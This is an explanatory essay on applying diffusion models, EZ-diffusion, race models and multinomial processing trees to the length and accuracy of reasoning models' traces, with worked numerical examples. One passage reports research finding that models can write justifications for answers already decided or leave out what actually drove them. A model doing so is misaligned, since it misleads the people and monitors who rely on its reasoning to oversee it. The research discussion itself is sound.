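# Can Cognitive Process Models Explain the Length of an AI Model's Reasoning?

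## Why the length of a reasoning trace is ambiguous

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. The length of this working is measured in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. It varies a good deal, even on the same question. For example, a model might average 400 tokens of working when asked only "Is 1,003 a prime number?", and 800 when a few paragraphs of other text come before the question. Psychologists have formal models that explain why a person takes longer over one decision than over another. The question is whether those models could also explain the extra 400 tokens.

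### What a trace is and how it ends

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, a decoding procedure picks one, and the text with that token added becomes the input for the next step. Reasoning models work the same way but are trained differently. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this training for DeepSeek's models. A template required the model to put its reasoning between an opening and a closing "think" tag, and its answer after that. The text between the tags is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the number of tokens in it is the trace length.

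A reasoning trace normally ends when the model generates a closing tag, which happens when the decoding procedure selects that tag instead of another reasoning token. A trace can also end because it reaches a limit. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response that reaches its token limit comes back incomplete, possibly before any visible answer. The length of a trace cut off this way is only a minimum. Experimenters can also force a trace to end. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing marker partway through and had the model answer from what it had written so far.

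Training rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in DeepSeek's series, for correct final answers in the required format, but did not constrain the length or content of its reasoning. Its average response nevertheless grew steadily during training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Guo and colleagues report that its successor, DeepSeek-R1, writes more on complex problems than on simple ones, though it writes too much on some simple ones. Length is therefore somewhat related to difficulty, but this relationship emerged from training without being specified, so researchers have to infer what it means.

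### Four causes of the same 400 tokens

The text before the question might have raised the model's *caution*, which is how much evidence it requires before answering. After finding that 17 divides 1,003, the model now multiplies 17 by 59 to check, then repeats the long division.

Or the *evidence quality* might be lower, meaning that the evidence favours the correct answer less strongly or less consistently. Perhaps the extra text makes arithmetic errors more common. If one attempt at dividing by 17 leaves a remainder and the next does not, the model needs several more attempts to reach the amount of evidence required, which has not changed.

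*Response bias*, a leaning towards one answer regardless of the evidence, can also lengthen a reasoning trace. If the text includes a user's remark that 1,003 is surely prime, the model may start closer to "yes" and need more evidence to reach "no".

A trace may get longer only because the model uses more words, with no change in how it reaches its decision. In part of any trace, the model restates the question, recalls what a prime number is, or writes up a conclusion it has already reached. This part is the *non-decision component*, a term that also covers the part of a person's response time that does not go into reaching the decision.

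All four lengthen the average trace, so the two averages fit any of them, and any mixture. Accuracy helps. An experimenter can put the question to the model many times in each condition and count how often it gets to no, then do the same with a question whose correct answer is yes, such as whether 1,009 is prime. The table gives what each cause predicts if it acts alone and if the leaning is mild. (A strong enough leaning would end the trace at yes almost at once.)

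| Change in the second condition | Is 1,003 prime? (correct: no) | Is 1,009 prime? (correct: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher caution | Longer, more accurate | Longer, more accurate |
| Weaker evidence | Longer, less accurate | Longer, less accurate |
| Leaning towards yes | Longer, less accurate | Shorter, more accurate |
| More words outside the decision | Longer, equally accurate | Longer, equally accurate |

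Accuracy can't always distinguish higher caution from wordiness. If caution rises while the evidence gets worse, accuracy can stay the same, and the result looks like wordiness. Higher caution also looks like wordiness when a model already gets the question right every time, because its accuracy can't improve. It is harder to say whether the full distribution of lengths can distinguish the two in such cases.

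Changes this large occur in practice. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave several models the same problems alone, after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays, and as the second task in a conversation. The added context shortened the traces by up to 74 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview went from 12,927 tokens to 3,334 in the conversation, and its accuracy barely changed (89.6 to 88.7 percent). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 10,762 tokens to 3,711 after the Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent. The traces shrank by similar proportions, but the accuracy figures suggest that Gemini dropped unnecessary text, while gpt-oss-120b lost something necessary. Better evidence alone can't explain gpt-oss-120b's shorter traces, because it would have raised accuracy. Lower caution could explain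 them, though the Shakespeare may also have made the evidence worse.

The results for a third model, Qwen3-32B, are ambiguous in a different way. When the prompt began with Shakespeare, the model's first candidate answer came only 12.4 percent earlier in the trace, while the text after that answer shrank by 36.1 percent. The larger reduction after the answer suggests a lower standard for stopping. But if the model had already settled on its answer by then, the later checks were not part of the decision, and their shortening reflects a smaller non-decision component.

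Even a single word can change a trace's length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed that word to "To", kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. On grade-school maths problems, the smallest of their three models then wrote an average of 419 more tokens, compared with 1,461 after the original opening. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 86.3 percent. Most of the thousand or so missing tokens therefore did little for the answer, though the drop in accuracy suggests that a few were useful checks. Other long traces do seem to contain more deciding. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It found a median of 252 tokens when the model went straight to its final answer, and over 1,000 when it passed through more than six provisional answers. Either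 weak evidence or high caution could lead a model through that many provisional answers.

### One output or many

Counting how often a model reaches the answer "no" only makes sense if its output can vary between runs, which depends on the decoding procedure. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt has one fixed output, with one trace length and one answer. *Sampled decoding* draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt gives many different outputs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how freely the procedure explores the probabilities without changing what the model has learned.

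Cognitive process models need several sampled outputs per question because they predict a distribution of lengths, including how many traces are short, how far the tail of very long ones extends, and whether wrong answers come sooner or later than right ones. With only one output per question, an analyst can pool lengths across questions, but this mixes differences between the questions with variation in how the model handles any one of them. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) had this limitation because it used a public dataset with one nominally greedy output for each model and question. With such data, an analyst can test whether the models that fail a given problem write more than the models that solve it, but not whether one model writes more on the runs where it fails.

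A model's reasoning can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the greedy setting. *3DCodeBench* (2026) reports that repeated runs of Google's Gemini 3 models at this setting produced nearly identical final outputs but different reasoning. Greedy decoding also makes long outputs more repetitive, so a greedy trace may be long partly because the model is repeating itself. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives this repetition as a reason for sampling at a temperature of 0.6, typically with 4 to 64 responses per question. Many experiments draw fewer. Liu and colleagues drew three per question in each condition, and Zhai and colleagues drew three per problem, which is enough to estimate an average but hardly enough to show the shape of a distribution.

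### The same problem in human response times

Someone who takes two seconds over a yes-or-no judgement instead of one may be more careful, see the display less clearly, have expected the other answer, or just be slow to press the button. We can't tell which from the response time alone. The error rate alone isn't enough either, because people can make fewer mistakes by waiting for more evidence and answering more slowly.

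Psychologists got further by modelling answers and times together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the method to a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald published in 1945 for deciding between two hypotheses on noisy data. Cognitive scientists adapted it to describe human choice. In their sequential-sampling models, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the crossing determines both the answer and the time taken. The standard model for two-way choices is the diffusion model. At first it predicted that right and wrong answers would take equally long, which rarely matched human data. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff let the quality of the evidence vary from one trial to the next, which accounted for the slow errors people typically make. Psychologists could then use the model to estimate caution, evidence quality, response bias and non-decision time separately.

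Trace length looks like an obvious stand-in for response time, especially since the two correlate across problems. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how a researcher might map one onto the other, but warns that a difference in either need not mean a difference in the mechanism under study.

### What depends on the cause

Reading the trace may not settle the matter, even though a trace, unlike a person's silent deliberation, can be read wherever the developer shows it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* notes, from research on the faithfulness of chains of thought, that models can write justifications for answers already determined or leave out what drove those answers. For example, the user's remark that 1,003 is surely prime could tilt the answer without appearing in the trace.

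Readers also can't infer much from a trace's length unless they know the model. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 93.3 percent of problems in its third and fourth shortest groups and on 44.4 percent in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right on 84.4 percent in its longest group, better than in any of the six next-longest groups. They conclude that an unusually long trace is a sign of struggle in DeepSeek-R1 and more a matter of style in Qwen3. The groups contain different problems, so some of DeepSeek-R1's decline must reflect harder questions. Still, treating long traces as suspect would help a reader of DeepSeek-R1 far more than a reader of Qwen3.

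The same goes for anyone who monitors a model in use. An operator who watches only the token count would see a similar drop in Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b when the context changes, and could not tell that one of them had lost twenty points of accuracy. The operator would need to get the model to check its work again if the drop came from lower caution, but would not need to fix anything if it came from terser wording.

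Longer reasoning also costs developers more. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens but charges for them as output, and a single response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Developers can adjust an "effort" setting, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, describes as "soft guidance" on how readily and how deeply the model reasons. Lowering it saves money without reducing accuracy if it cuts only wordiness, but not if it cuts caution. Where the evidence is weak, supplying a clearer question may be cheaper than paying for more reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports growing evidence that longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy, and the possible savings look large. When Zhai and colleagues forced early answers, they found that 61 to 93 percent of the steps in correct traces came after the point where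 the model could first give the right answer. That probably overstates what a developer could safely cut, because the measure covers only traces that ended correctly and takes the earliest right answer, even if the model would have wavered afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how to proceed. Those who fit process models hold that answers and trace lengths together can separate caution, evidence quality, response bias and the non-decision component, much as answers and response times do for people. Others would measure length only as a statistical trait on which models differ, without fitting a process model or making any claim about the cause. Still others deny that the length of a trace measures how long a decision takes. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), for instance, reports that the link between trace length and problem difficulty disappeared on problems whose structure differed enough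 from familiar ones.

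## The case for sequential-sampling models

When traces get longer and accuracy stays the same, it is hard to tell higher caution from plain wordiness. Supporters of process models reply that higher caution should also make trace lengths vary more from run to run, while a fixed amount of extra wording should not. The diffusion model makes this prediction exact, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

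### How the diffusion model works

Suppose an AI model has to decide whether 1,003 is prime. Let *X* be the balance of evidence at a given moment. *X* starts between two boundaries, 0 for the wrong answer and *a* for the right answer, and moves until it hits one of them. The boundary it hits determines the answer, and the time it takes to get there is the decision time, measured in tokens instead of seconds for a reasoning trace.

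*Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which presents a fast way of fitting the model, describes the movement as a steady drift with random fluctuations on top. In symbols:

dX = v dt + s dW

Here dW is the random part, a tiny step of Brownian motion. The model has five quantities:

- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which X moves towards the right answer. It represents evidence quality.
- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries. It represents caution.
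- The starting point, z, represents response bias. A start halfway between the boundaries means no bias.
- The noise, s, is the size of the random fluctuations.
- The non-decision time, which corresponds to the non-decision component of a trace, comes on top of the decision time.

Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling v, a, z and s together changes none of the predictions. Psychologists therefore fix s at a convenient value and estimate the rest. This needs care with language models, because sampling temperature is an obvious source of randomness. If a higher temperature doubled s, an analyst who kept s fixed would see the estimates of v and a halve, and might wrongly conclude that the language model had become less cautious.

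Two formulas give the accuracy and the average decision time:

P(correct) = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

Mean decision time = (aP − z) / v

The formula for time is average net distance divided by speed. X starts at z and finishes at a with probability P and at 0 otherwise, so its average finishing point is aP and the average net distance is aP − z. The formula for accuracy uses the fact that the average of exp(−2vX/s²) stays constant while X moves. This quantity starts at exp(−2vz/s²) and ends at exp(−2va/s²) with probability P, or at 1 with probability 1 − P. Setting the starting value equal to the average final value and solving for P gives the formula.

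### The four causes in numbers

The baseline has v = 1, a = 2, z = 1 and no non-decision time, with s = 1 throughout. Accuracy is 0.865 / 0.982, or 88 percent, and the mean time is 2 × 0.88 − 1, or 0.76. If one unit of time stands for 1,000 tokens, the average trace has 760 tokens. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Correct | Mean length | Standard deviation |
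|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| More caution (a = 2.27, start still halfway) | 91% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Weaker evidence (v = 0.5) | 73% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.16 of pure writing | 88% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Start at 1.4, towards answer A; A is right | 96% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Start at 1.4, towards answer A; B is right | 71% | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Three different changes produce the same average of 920 tokens. An experimenter can detect weaker evidence from the errors, and can also detect bias from them by including both questions where A is right and questions where B is right. In the formulas, z is the distance from the wrong answer's boundary, so a start of 1.4 when A is right becomes 0.6 when B is right. Bias also makes the length of a trace depend on which answer it ends in. With the start at 1.4, traces that end in A average 0.49 and traces that end in B average 0.96, whichever answer is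 right. With an unbiased start, right and wrong answers take equally long in this simple version of the model.

The two remaining causes, caution and wordiness, differ in accuracy by only three points in the table, and slightly weaker evidence can remove that difference. If a rises to 2.2 and v falls to 0.91, accuracy is 88 percent and the mean is 0.92, exactly as if the model had added 160 tokens of writing. But the standard deviation is 0.71 instead of 0.58. A fixed amount of extra writing lengthens every trace equally, which leaves the spread unchanged. Wider boundaries give random fluctuations more time to act, so some traces run much longer than others. If the sequential-sampling model's assumptions hold, the spread of lengths can therefore distinguish caution from wordiness even when accuracy and average length are the same.

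### Recovering the causes with EZ-diffusion

The full diffusion model requires whole distributions of times for right and wrong answers, along with specialised software. In 2007, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam published a shortcut, EZ-diffusion, that takes only the accuracy P, the mean time and the variance V. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) It runs the formulas backwards in four steps:

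1. Compute L = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of a correct answer.
2. For accuracy above one half, the drift rate is v = s × [L(LP² − LP + P − ½) / V]^¼.
3. The boundary separation is a = s²L / v.
4. Work out the mean decision time from v and a, and subtract it from the observed mean. The remainder is the non-decision time.

Suppose an experimenter observes 88 percent accuracy, a mean of 0.92 and a variance of 0.34. Then L is about 2, the bracket comes to 1, and v = 1 and a = 2. The decision accounts for 0.76 of the mean, leaving 0.16 for writing. If the variance is 0.50 instead, the same steps give v = 0.91 and a = 2.2, and nothing is left for writing. The mean is used only in the last step. The estimates of evidence quality (v) and caution (a) come entirely from the accuracy and the variance, yet studies of trace length usually report the mean.

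*The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, does this arithmetic. Its instructions include a warning that changing the unit rescales variance by the square of the conversion factor, which would also apply to switching from tokens to thousands of tokens.

The shortcut makes strong assumptions. The start must be unbiased, and the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time must be the same on every run. An experimenter can check for bias by comparing the lengths of A answers and B answers, as above. *EZ does it! Extensions of the EZ-diffusion model* describes a version that also estimates the starting point, and introduces "Robust EZ", which allows for contaminants, meaning stray responses that did not come from the decision process. A trace that gets stuck repeating itself would be a contaminant.

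A constant non-decision time is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for traces. If a model with the baseline settings adds a 1,160-token write-up to about one trace in seven, the mean rises to 0.92 and the variance to 0.50. EZ-diffusion then returns a = 2.2, v = 0.91 and a non-decision time of zero. It attributes the whole change to caution and evidence, though only the writing has changed. Fitting the entire distribution would give an analyst more information, because distributions with the same mean and variance can have different shapes.

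Real traces probably vary in this way. The first word alone affects how much a model writes, and Liu and colleagues found that under ordinary sampling most traces open with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Repeated samples may therefore mix several writing styles, so it would make sense to sort traces by opening word before fitting a sequential-sampling model.

### More than two answers

The diffusion model covers only two answers, so it suits a yes-or-no question about 1,003 but not a four-option exam question, let alone a maths problem whose answer could be any number. *Race models* give each answer its own accumulator of evidence. The first accumulator to reach its threshold determines the answer, and the total time is its finishing time plus the non-decision component.

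*CogFormer* (2026) describes one of these, the racing diffusion model, in which the accumulators are noisy and independent of each other. Another, the linear ballistic accumulator, has no noise within a decision. In the version in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), each accumulator starts at a random height and rises in a straight line, at a speed that varies randomly from trial to trial. If the threshold is 2, an accumulator that starts at 0.5 and rises at a speed of 1 finishes at time 1.5, before one that starts at 0 and rises at 1.2, which finishes at 1.67. Errors happen when the accumulator for a wrong answer happens to start high or rise fast.

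In this model, caution is the distance from the average starting point to the threshold, evidence quality is how much faster the right answer's accumulator climbs than the others, and response bias is a head start for one accumulator. However, when the accumulators are independent, evidence for one answer does not count against another. That seems wrong for the question of whether 1,003 is prime, where finding that 17 × 59 = 1,003 both supports "no" and rules out "yes". Open-ended problems are also harder to model because the analyst must choose which answers get an accumulator, perhaps by giving all the wrong answers a single one.

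Some evidence from human choices favours the diffusion model over race models where both apply. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, analysed an experiment on choices between rewards at different dates. They estimated each person's preferences from 100 choices and predicted 40 more. The diffusion model was wrong on an average of 6 percent of these and did better than a race model. It also predicted more accurately with response times than with choices alone. This supports the general idea behind process models, that response times carry information that choices lack, but it can't show that trace lengths carry the same information.

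### Tests of the parameters in people

A model can fit data well even if its parameters don't mean what their names suggest. The direct test is to change one thing about a task and see whether the matching parameter changes. In experiments published in 2004, 36 students at the University of Trier judged whether a square made of orange and blue pixels was mostly orange or mostly blue. The standard mix was 53 to 47, but in one block of trials it was 51.5 to 48.5, which made the main colour harder to identify. In another block, the students had twice as long to answer and were told to avoid mistakes. In a third, they had to press both answer keys with the same finger, starting from a key between them.

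The drift rate for orange squares fell from 0.89 to 0.46 when the colours were harder to distinguish, and the drift rate for blue squares fell by a similar proportion. The boundary separation rose from 1.18 to 1.37 when the students tried to avoid mistakes. The one-finger rule raised the non-decision time from 0.47 to 0.73 seconds. A second experiment tested bias with 24 other students, who earned more for one colour when right and lost less for it when wrong. The starting point shifted towards the better-paid colour, and no other parameter changed significantly.

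In the first experiment, instructions to be accurate also raised the non-decision time slightly, and the one-finger rule shifted the starting point and one of the drift rates. People under less time pressure may move more slowly, which would explain the longer non-decision time, but the researchers could not readily explain the other shifts. Still, each of the four parameters moved in the predicted direction when the experiment targeted it. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, use three further experiments to illustrate how manipulations affect three components of the model.

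The method has also changed how psychologists interpret slowness. In one task, people judged whether the number of asterisks on a screen was typical of a "high" or a "low" set. Older adults responded more slowly than younger ones and were slightly more accurate. In a fitted diffusion model, most of their slowness came from caution and about 50 milliseconds came from non-decision time, while their evidence was as good as the younger group's or slightly better. Someone comparing two reasoning models would like to be able to explain in the same way why one writes longer traces.

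### Longer decisions

Psychologists developed the diffusion model for decisions that take a second or two, and the Trier students had 1.5 seconds in most blocks. A reasoning trace has many steps, and the evidence need not arrive at a steady rate. Unlike someone judging the colour of a square, an AI model checking whether 1,003 is prime can gather evidence for the wrong answer through most of its trace and then find proof of the right one. If it tries 3, 7, 11 and 13, each failure to divide 1,003 makes "prime" look a little more likely, until it tries 17, which divides the number exactly.

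The limit on time may be less strict than it looks. Lerche and Voss (2019), in *Experimental validation of the diffusion model based on a slow response time*, repeated the tests of the model's parameters in a slower task, and later work treats their results as support for the usual interpretation of those parameters. But a slower task may still involve only one decision, so the results address the length of reasoning more than its many steps.

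Psychologists have also extended the model to tasks that need more thought. The Q-diffusion model divides a person's drift rate by the item's difficulty, and their boundary separation by the time pressure the item creates. Malaiya's *Fitting a drift-diffusion Item Response Theory model to complex cognition response times* reports that Q-diffusion has successfully modelled answers and times in tests of chess ability and English spelling. Malaiya then tried it on simulated problem solving, with 500 participants doing 20 tasks each. The simulations used a fast steady drift, a slow steady drift, one that grew exponentially, and one that stayed low until the process was about three quarters of the way up and then became ten times as fast. The last pattern resembles the progress of a solver who gets little done and then sees the answer.

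The fitted model matched the average times in all four cases, but it matched their spread less well. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to separate causes, because the spread distinguishes caution from wordiness. The mismatch also appeared when the drift rate was constant, so changes in drift rate within a problem can't fully explain it. Malaiya suggests adding variation between trials and between participants, and letting the drift rate change during a trial.

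Diffusion models can also fail on simple problems. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, fitted a diffusion model to 14 datasets on gambles, with 1,388 people and almost 200,000 choices. The model fitted response times rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble or chose between simple ones, but satisfactorily when they chose between gambles with several possible prizes. Its estimates of people's preferences agreed well with those of a model that ignored response times, even where it fitted those times poorly. A model of reasoning traces could likewise give plausible parameters while getting the lengths wrong, so an analyst would have to check the predicted lengths separately.

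One advantage of language models is that researchers can stop a trace at any point, ask for an answer, and see how the model's leaning develops. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines drift as the expected change, from one step to the next, in the probability that an elicited answer would be correct. If drift is positive, further reasoning should improve the current answer, and if it is negative, further reasoning should make it worse. This drift isn't the diffusion model's v, because it is a change in the chance of being right, but similar measurements could show whether the evidence in a trace builds up steadily or in jumps. With people, researchers usually have to infer this from the final answers and times.

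### The data a fit would need

To fit a diffusion model to traces, a researcher needs many samples of the same question, including both right and wrong answers, with no cap on length. One rule of thumb from human research is to collect about ten wrong answers per condition to estimate how long errors take, which means 200 responses at an error rate of 5 percent. EZ-diffusion needs less information about errors, but in simulations its estimates varied considerably with 50 responses and became fairly stable at 250. It fails at perfect accuracy because the log-odds are infinite. Analysts can avoid this by counting half an error, but the estimate of caution then depends partly on that convention.

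This many responses are easier to collect from a language model than from a person, because a person who has already answered "Is 1,003 prime?" will remember the answer, while each run of a model starts fresh. If the traces for 1,003 and 1,009 both average 400 tokens when the question appears alone and 800 when it follows extra text, sampling each question 250 times in each condition would produce 1,000 traces and about 600,000 tokens.

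Existing datasets were mostly made for other purposes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", has a design close to what is needed. It drew eight uncapped samples per item and used the same temperature and other sampling settings in every condition, but eight samples are far too few to estimate a distribution. *ShorterBetter* (2025) drew ten responses to each of 150 problems to compare right and wrong traces, and had to leave out every problem on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong. The single-output data that Wang analysed also contain few errors on some tasks. Each model made only five to eight errors on a set of relational-reasoning problems, and Wang excluded the arithmetic problems because they were so easy for the models.

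Caps on length distort the data in a different way. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cut traces off at 2,048 tokens in its thinking-mode experiments. On one test, a small Qwen3 model reached the cap in 41.9 percent of cases after one kind of training and 35.5 percent after another. Statistical methods can handle lengths known only to exceed some value, but the experiments also forced an answer from each cut-off trace by adding an answer marker. An answer obtained that way does not show that the evidence had reached a boundary. A cap also removes the longest traces, which shrinks the variance in length. At a given accuracy, EZ-diffusion would then overstate evidence quality and understate caution.

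Software for fitting sequential-sampling models already exists. *HSSM* (Fengler, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python toolbox that fits many kinds of them. The toolbox is hierarchical, so it can estimate values for individuals and for the group together. A researcher could treat questions or AI models the way psychologists treat participants, and so need fewer samples of each.

### No full fit so far

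Searches of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no published study that fits a full diffusion model to a language model's answers and trace lengths. The case for fitting one therefore rests on the mathematics and on research on humans.

Several studies come close to this approach, and some use the same vocabulary for something else. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* describes "drift-diffusion processes" in eight models, but it uses the term for changes in the hidden state, the set of numbers a model computes internally, from one sentence of reasoning to the next. The study does not use boundaries to explain when a trace ends. In *Thinker-DDM*, Na, Wang and colleagues use a drift-diffusion process to make a language model's translations more like the deliberate choices of a human translator. They aim to improve the output, whereas a cognitive fit would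 take the output as given and estimate what produced it.

Other researchers have fitted cognitive or statistical models that have no diffusion process to LLM behaviour. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) measures people and LLMs on the same scales for memory, strategy, choice bias and awareness of hidden information. It shows that at least some parameters of this type can be estimated from a language model's choices, and that extended reasoning moves them towards human values. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) does use accuracy and trace length together, but it treats them as statistical traits and does not describe how a decision unfolds.

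In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) used the closest task, which they borrowed from research on how people and animals accumulate evidence. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They varied the number of letters from 20 to 60, and the coherence, which is the difference between the two counts as a share of all the target letters. The models answered better after a reasoning trace than they did directly, at every sequence length and coherence.

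Coherence corresponds to evidence quality, so a diffusion model predicts longer traces when coherence is low. Xue and colleagues did find this, but the effect was weak. The number of letters had a much larger effect, even though the longer sequences had bigger differences between the counts. Example traces suggest that this is because the models went back over the letters, wrote out running counts, and sometimes checked them again. A model that counts every letter once has to write more for 60 letters than for 20, however cautious it is and however clear the answer. A diffusion model could treat this counting as a non-decision component that grows with the input, but most of the trace might then fall outside the decision that the diffusion model is supposed to explain. To fit a diffusion model to this task, an experimenter would do best to keep the number of letters fixed, vary only the coherence,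 and draw a few hundred samples at each level.

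## The case for multinomial processing trees

A diffusion model describes a decision as one gradual process, but reasoning often consists of separate steps, each of which can succeed or fail. A multinomial processing tree assigns a probability to each hidden step and uses these to calculate how often each answer should occur. In its basic form, it requires only counts of answers, not trace lengths. It can also separate causes that a diffusion model combines, such as having no bias and having a bias but overcoming it.

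### From hidden steps to answer frequencies

Suppose an AI model correctly answers "yes" to "Is 1,009 prime?" on 90 percent of runs, and correctly answers "no" to "Is 1,003 prime?" on 80 percent. A simple tree for these answers has two steps. The model works out the right answer with probability D. If it fails, it guesses, and the guess is "yes" with probability G. To get the probability of a right answer, multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the branches that end in that answer:

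P(correct for 1,009) = D + (1 − D)G

P(correct for 1,003) = D + (1 − D)(1 − G)

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 + D. The observed rates add up to 1.7, so D is 0.7, and the first equation then gives a G of 0.67. If the two questions are equally hard, the model works out the answer on 70 percent of runs and leans towards "yes" when it guesses.

Psychologists use trees like this one for many tasks. *Parametric Order Constraints in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* (2014) gives the example of a memory test, in which a person may detect that an item is old, detect that it is new, or detect neither.

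### The Quad model

In the implicit association test, or IAT, people sort items using two keys. In one version, the items are flowers, insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words. In the compatible block, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones. The incompatible block reverses this pairing. Most people are slower in the incompatible block, and researchers often treat the difference in response times as a measure of how strongly people associate flowers with pleasantness. The best-known version uses names or faces of Black and White people instead of flowers and insects.

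The difference in times can't distinguish someone with a weak association from someone with a strong association who usually overcomes it. Conrey, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Separating Multiple Processes in Implicit Social Cognition*, proposed a tree that can. Their Quad model has four probabilities:

- AC is the probability that the item activates an association, such as the one between roses and pleasantness.
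- D is the probability that the person can detect the right answer.
- OB is the probability that the person overcomes an active association when it conflicts with the answer they have detected.
- G is the probability of guessing correctly with no active association and no detected answer. (Strictly, G is a leaning towards one key, so 1 − G replaces it when the other key is correct. At 0.5 this makes no difference.)

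On a compatible trial, an active association always leads to the right key. On an incompatible trial it leads to the wrong one, unless the person both detects the right answer and overcomes the association. The probabilities of a correct response are therefore:

P(correct, compatible) = AC + (1 − AC)D + (1 − AC)(1 − D)G

P(correct, incompatible) = AC × D × OB + (1 − AC)D + (1 − AC)(1 − D)G

Conrey and colleagues first fitted the model to 29 students who sorted flowers and insects. They allowed AC to differ between flowers and insects, and OB to differ between pictures and words, which made six parameters. The fitting procedure adjusts the parameters until the predicted error rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was no bigger than chance would produce, so the tree fit the data. The estimates were 0.88 for D, 0.38 for AC with flowers, and 0.13 for AC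 with insects. To check whether a step is needed, researchers fix its probability at zero and see whether the fit gets significantly worse. The fit got significantly worse for both the flower and the insect associations.

### Two explanations of the same error rates

More than one explanation may fit the same data well. For example, the table shows two people who have the same error rates even though one has a stronger association than the other.

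| | AC | D | OB | G | Correct, compatible | Correct, incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger association | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 93% | 79.8% |
| Weaker association | 0.20 | 0.825 | 0.412 | 0.50 | 93% | 79.8% |

For the person with the stronger association, the compatible rate is 0.30 + 0.56 + 0.07, and the incompatible rate is 0.168 + 0.56 + 0.07. This person overcomes the association 70 percent of the time, while the other overcomes a weaker one only 41 percent of the time. The two people look alike because the gap between the rates is AC × (1 − D × OB), so a strong association that people usually overcome can leave the same gap as a weak one that they seldom overcome. Even with G fixed at 0.5, any AC between about 0.13 and 0.49 fits these two rates perfectly.

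Older models avoid this problem by having only two parameters, but they give different estimates from the same data. They come from process dissociation, a method the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity. In his original version, an automatic tendency matters only when control fails, and the equations have the same form as those for the prime numbers. For the rates in the table, this version gives a control of 0.73 and an automatic tendency of 0.74. In a 1994 version, the automatic tendency acts first, and control matters only if that tendency doesn't determine the response. The same rates then give a control of 0.92 and an automatic tendency of 0.13. Both versions match the data exactly. Conrey and colleagues object that the 1994 version also can't distinguish a person who has no association from one who overcomes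 it every time.

An experimenter can distinguish the two people in the table by adding a condition in which associations play no part. The IAT has practice blocks in which people sort only flowers and insects. If no association affects these trials, their accuracy is D + (1 − D)G, which is 90 percent for the person with the stronger association and 91.25 percent for the other. The experimenter can use this accuracy to calculate D, and then use the other two rates to calculate AC and OB. But the difference in accuracy is so small that measuring it reliably would take over 2,000 practice responses.

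Another way is to change D alone, for example by blurring the pictures until accuracy on compatible trials falls to 82.5 percent. If AC and OB stay the same, accuracy on incompatible trials should fall to 63 percent with the stronger association but only to 67 percent with the weaker one.

A time limit is less suitable because it affects more than one parameter. When Conrey and colleagues gave 30 students a response window of under half a second, D was 0.78, compared with 0.89 in a group of 17 with no limit, and OB for names was 0.22 instead of 0.85. The experiment supports the interpretation of the parameters, since both kinds of control fell under time pressure while a single set of AC values fitted both groups. Another experiment tested guessing by showing one group three times as many pleasant words as unpleasant ones and the other group the reverse. G was 0.81 when the right-hand key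 was usually correct and 0.42 when the left-hand key was, and the other parameters could stay equal. These samples were small, however, so a modest change in AC could have gone unnoticed.

The parameters also predict response times, even though they are estimated only from errors. Among 42 students who took a Black–White IAT, those with higher AC had larger differences in response time between the blocks, and those with higher OB for names had smaller ones. This is encouraging for explaining trace lengths with a tree. However, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) analysed six datasets with 2,036 people who each took the race IAT twice, and found that the parameters for accuracy were reasonably stable from one occasion to the next but those for associations were not.

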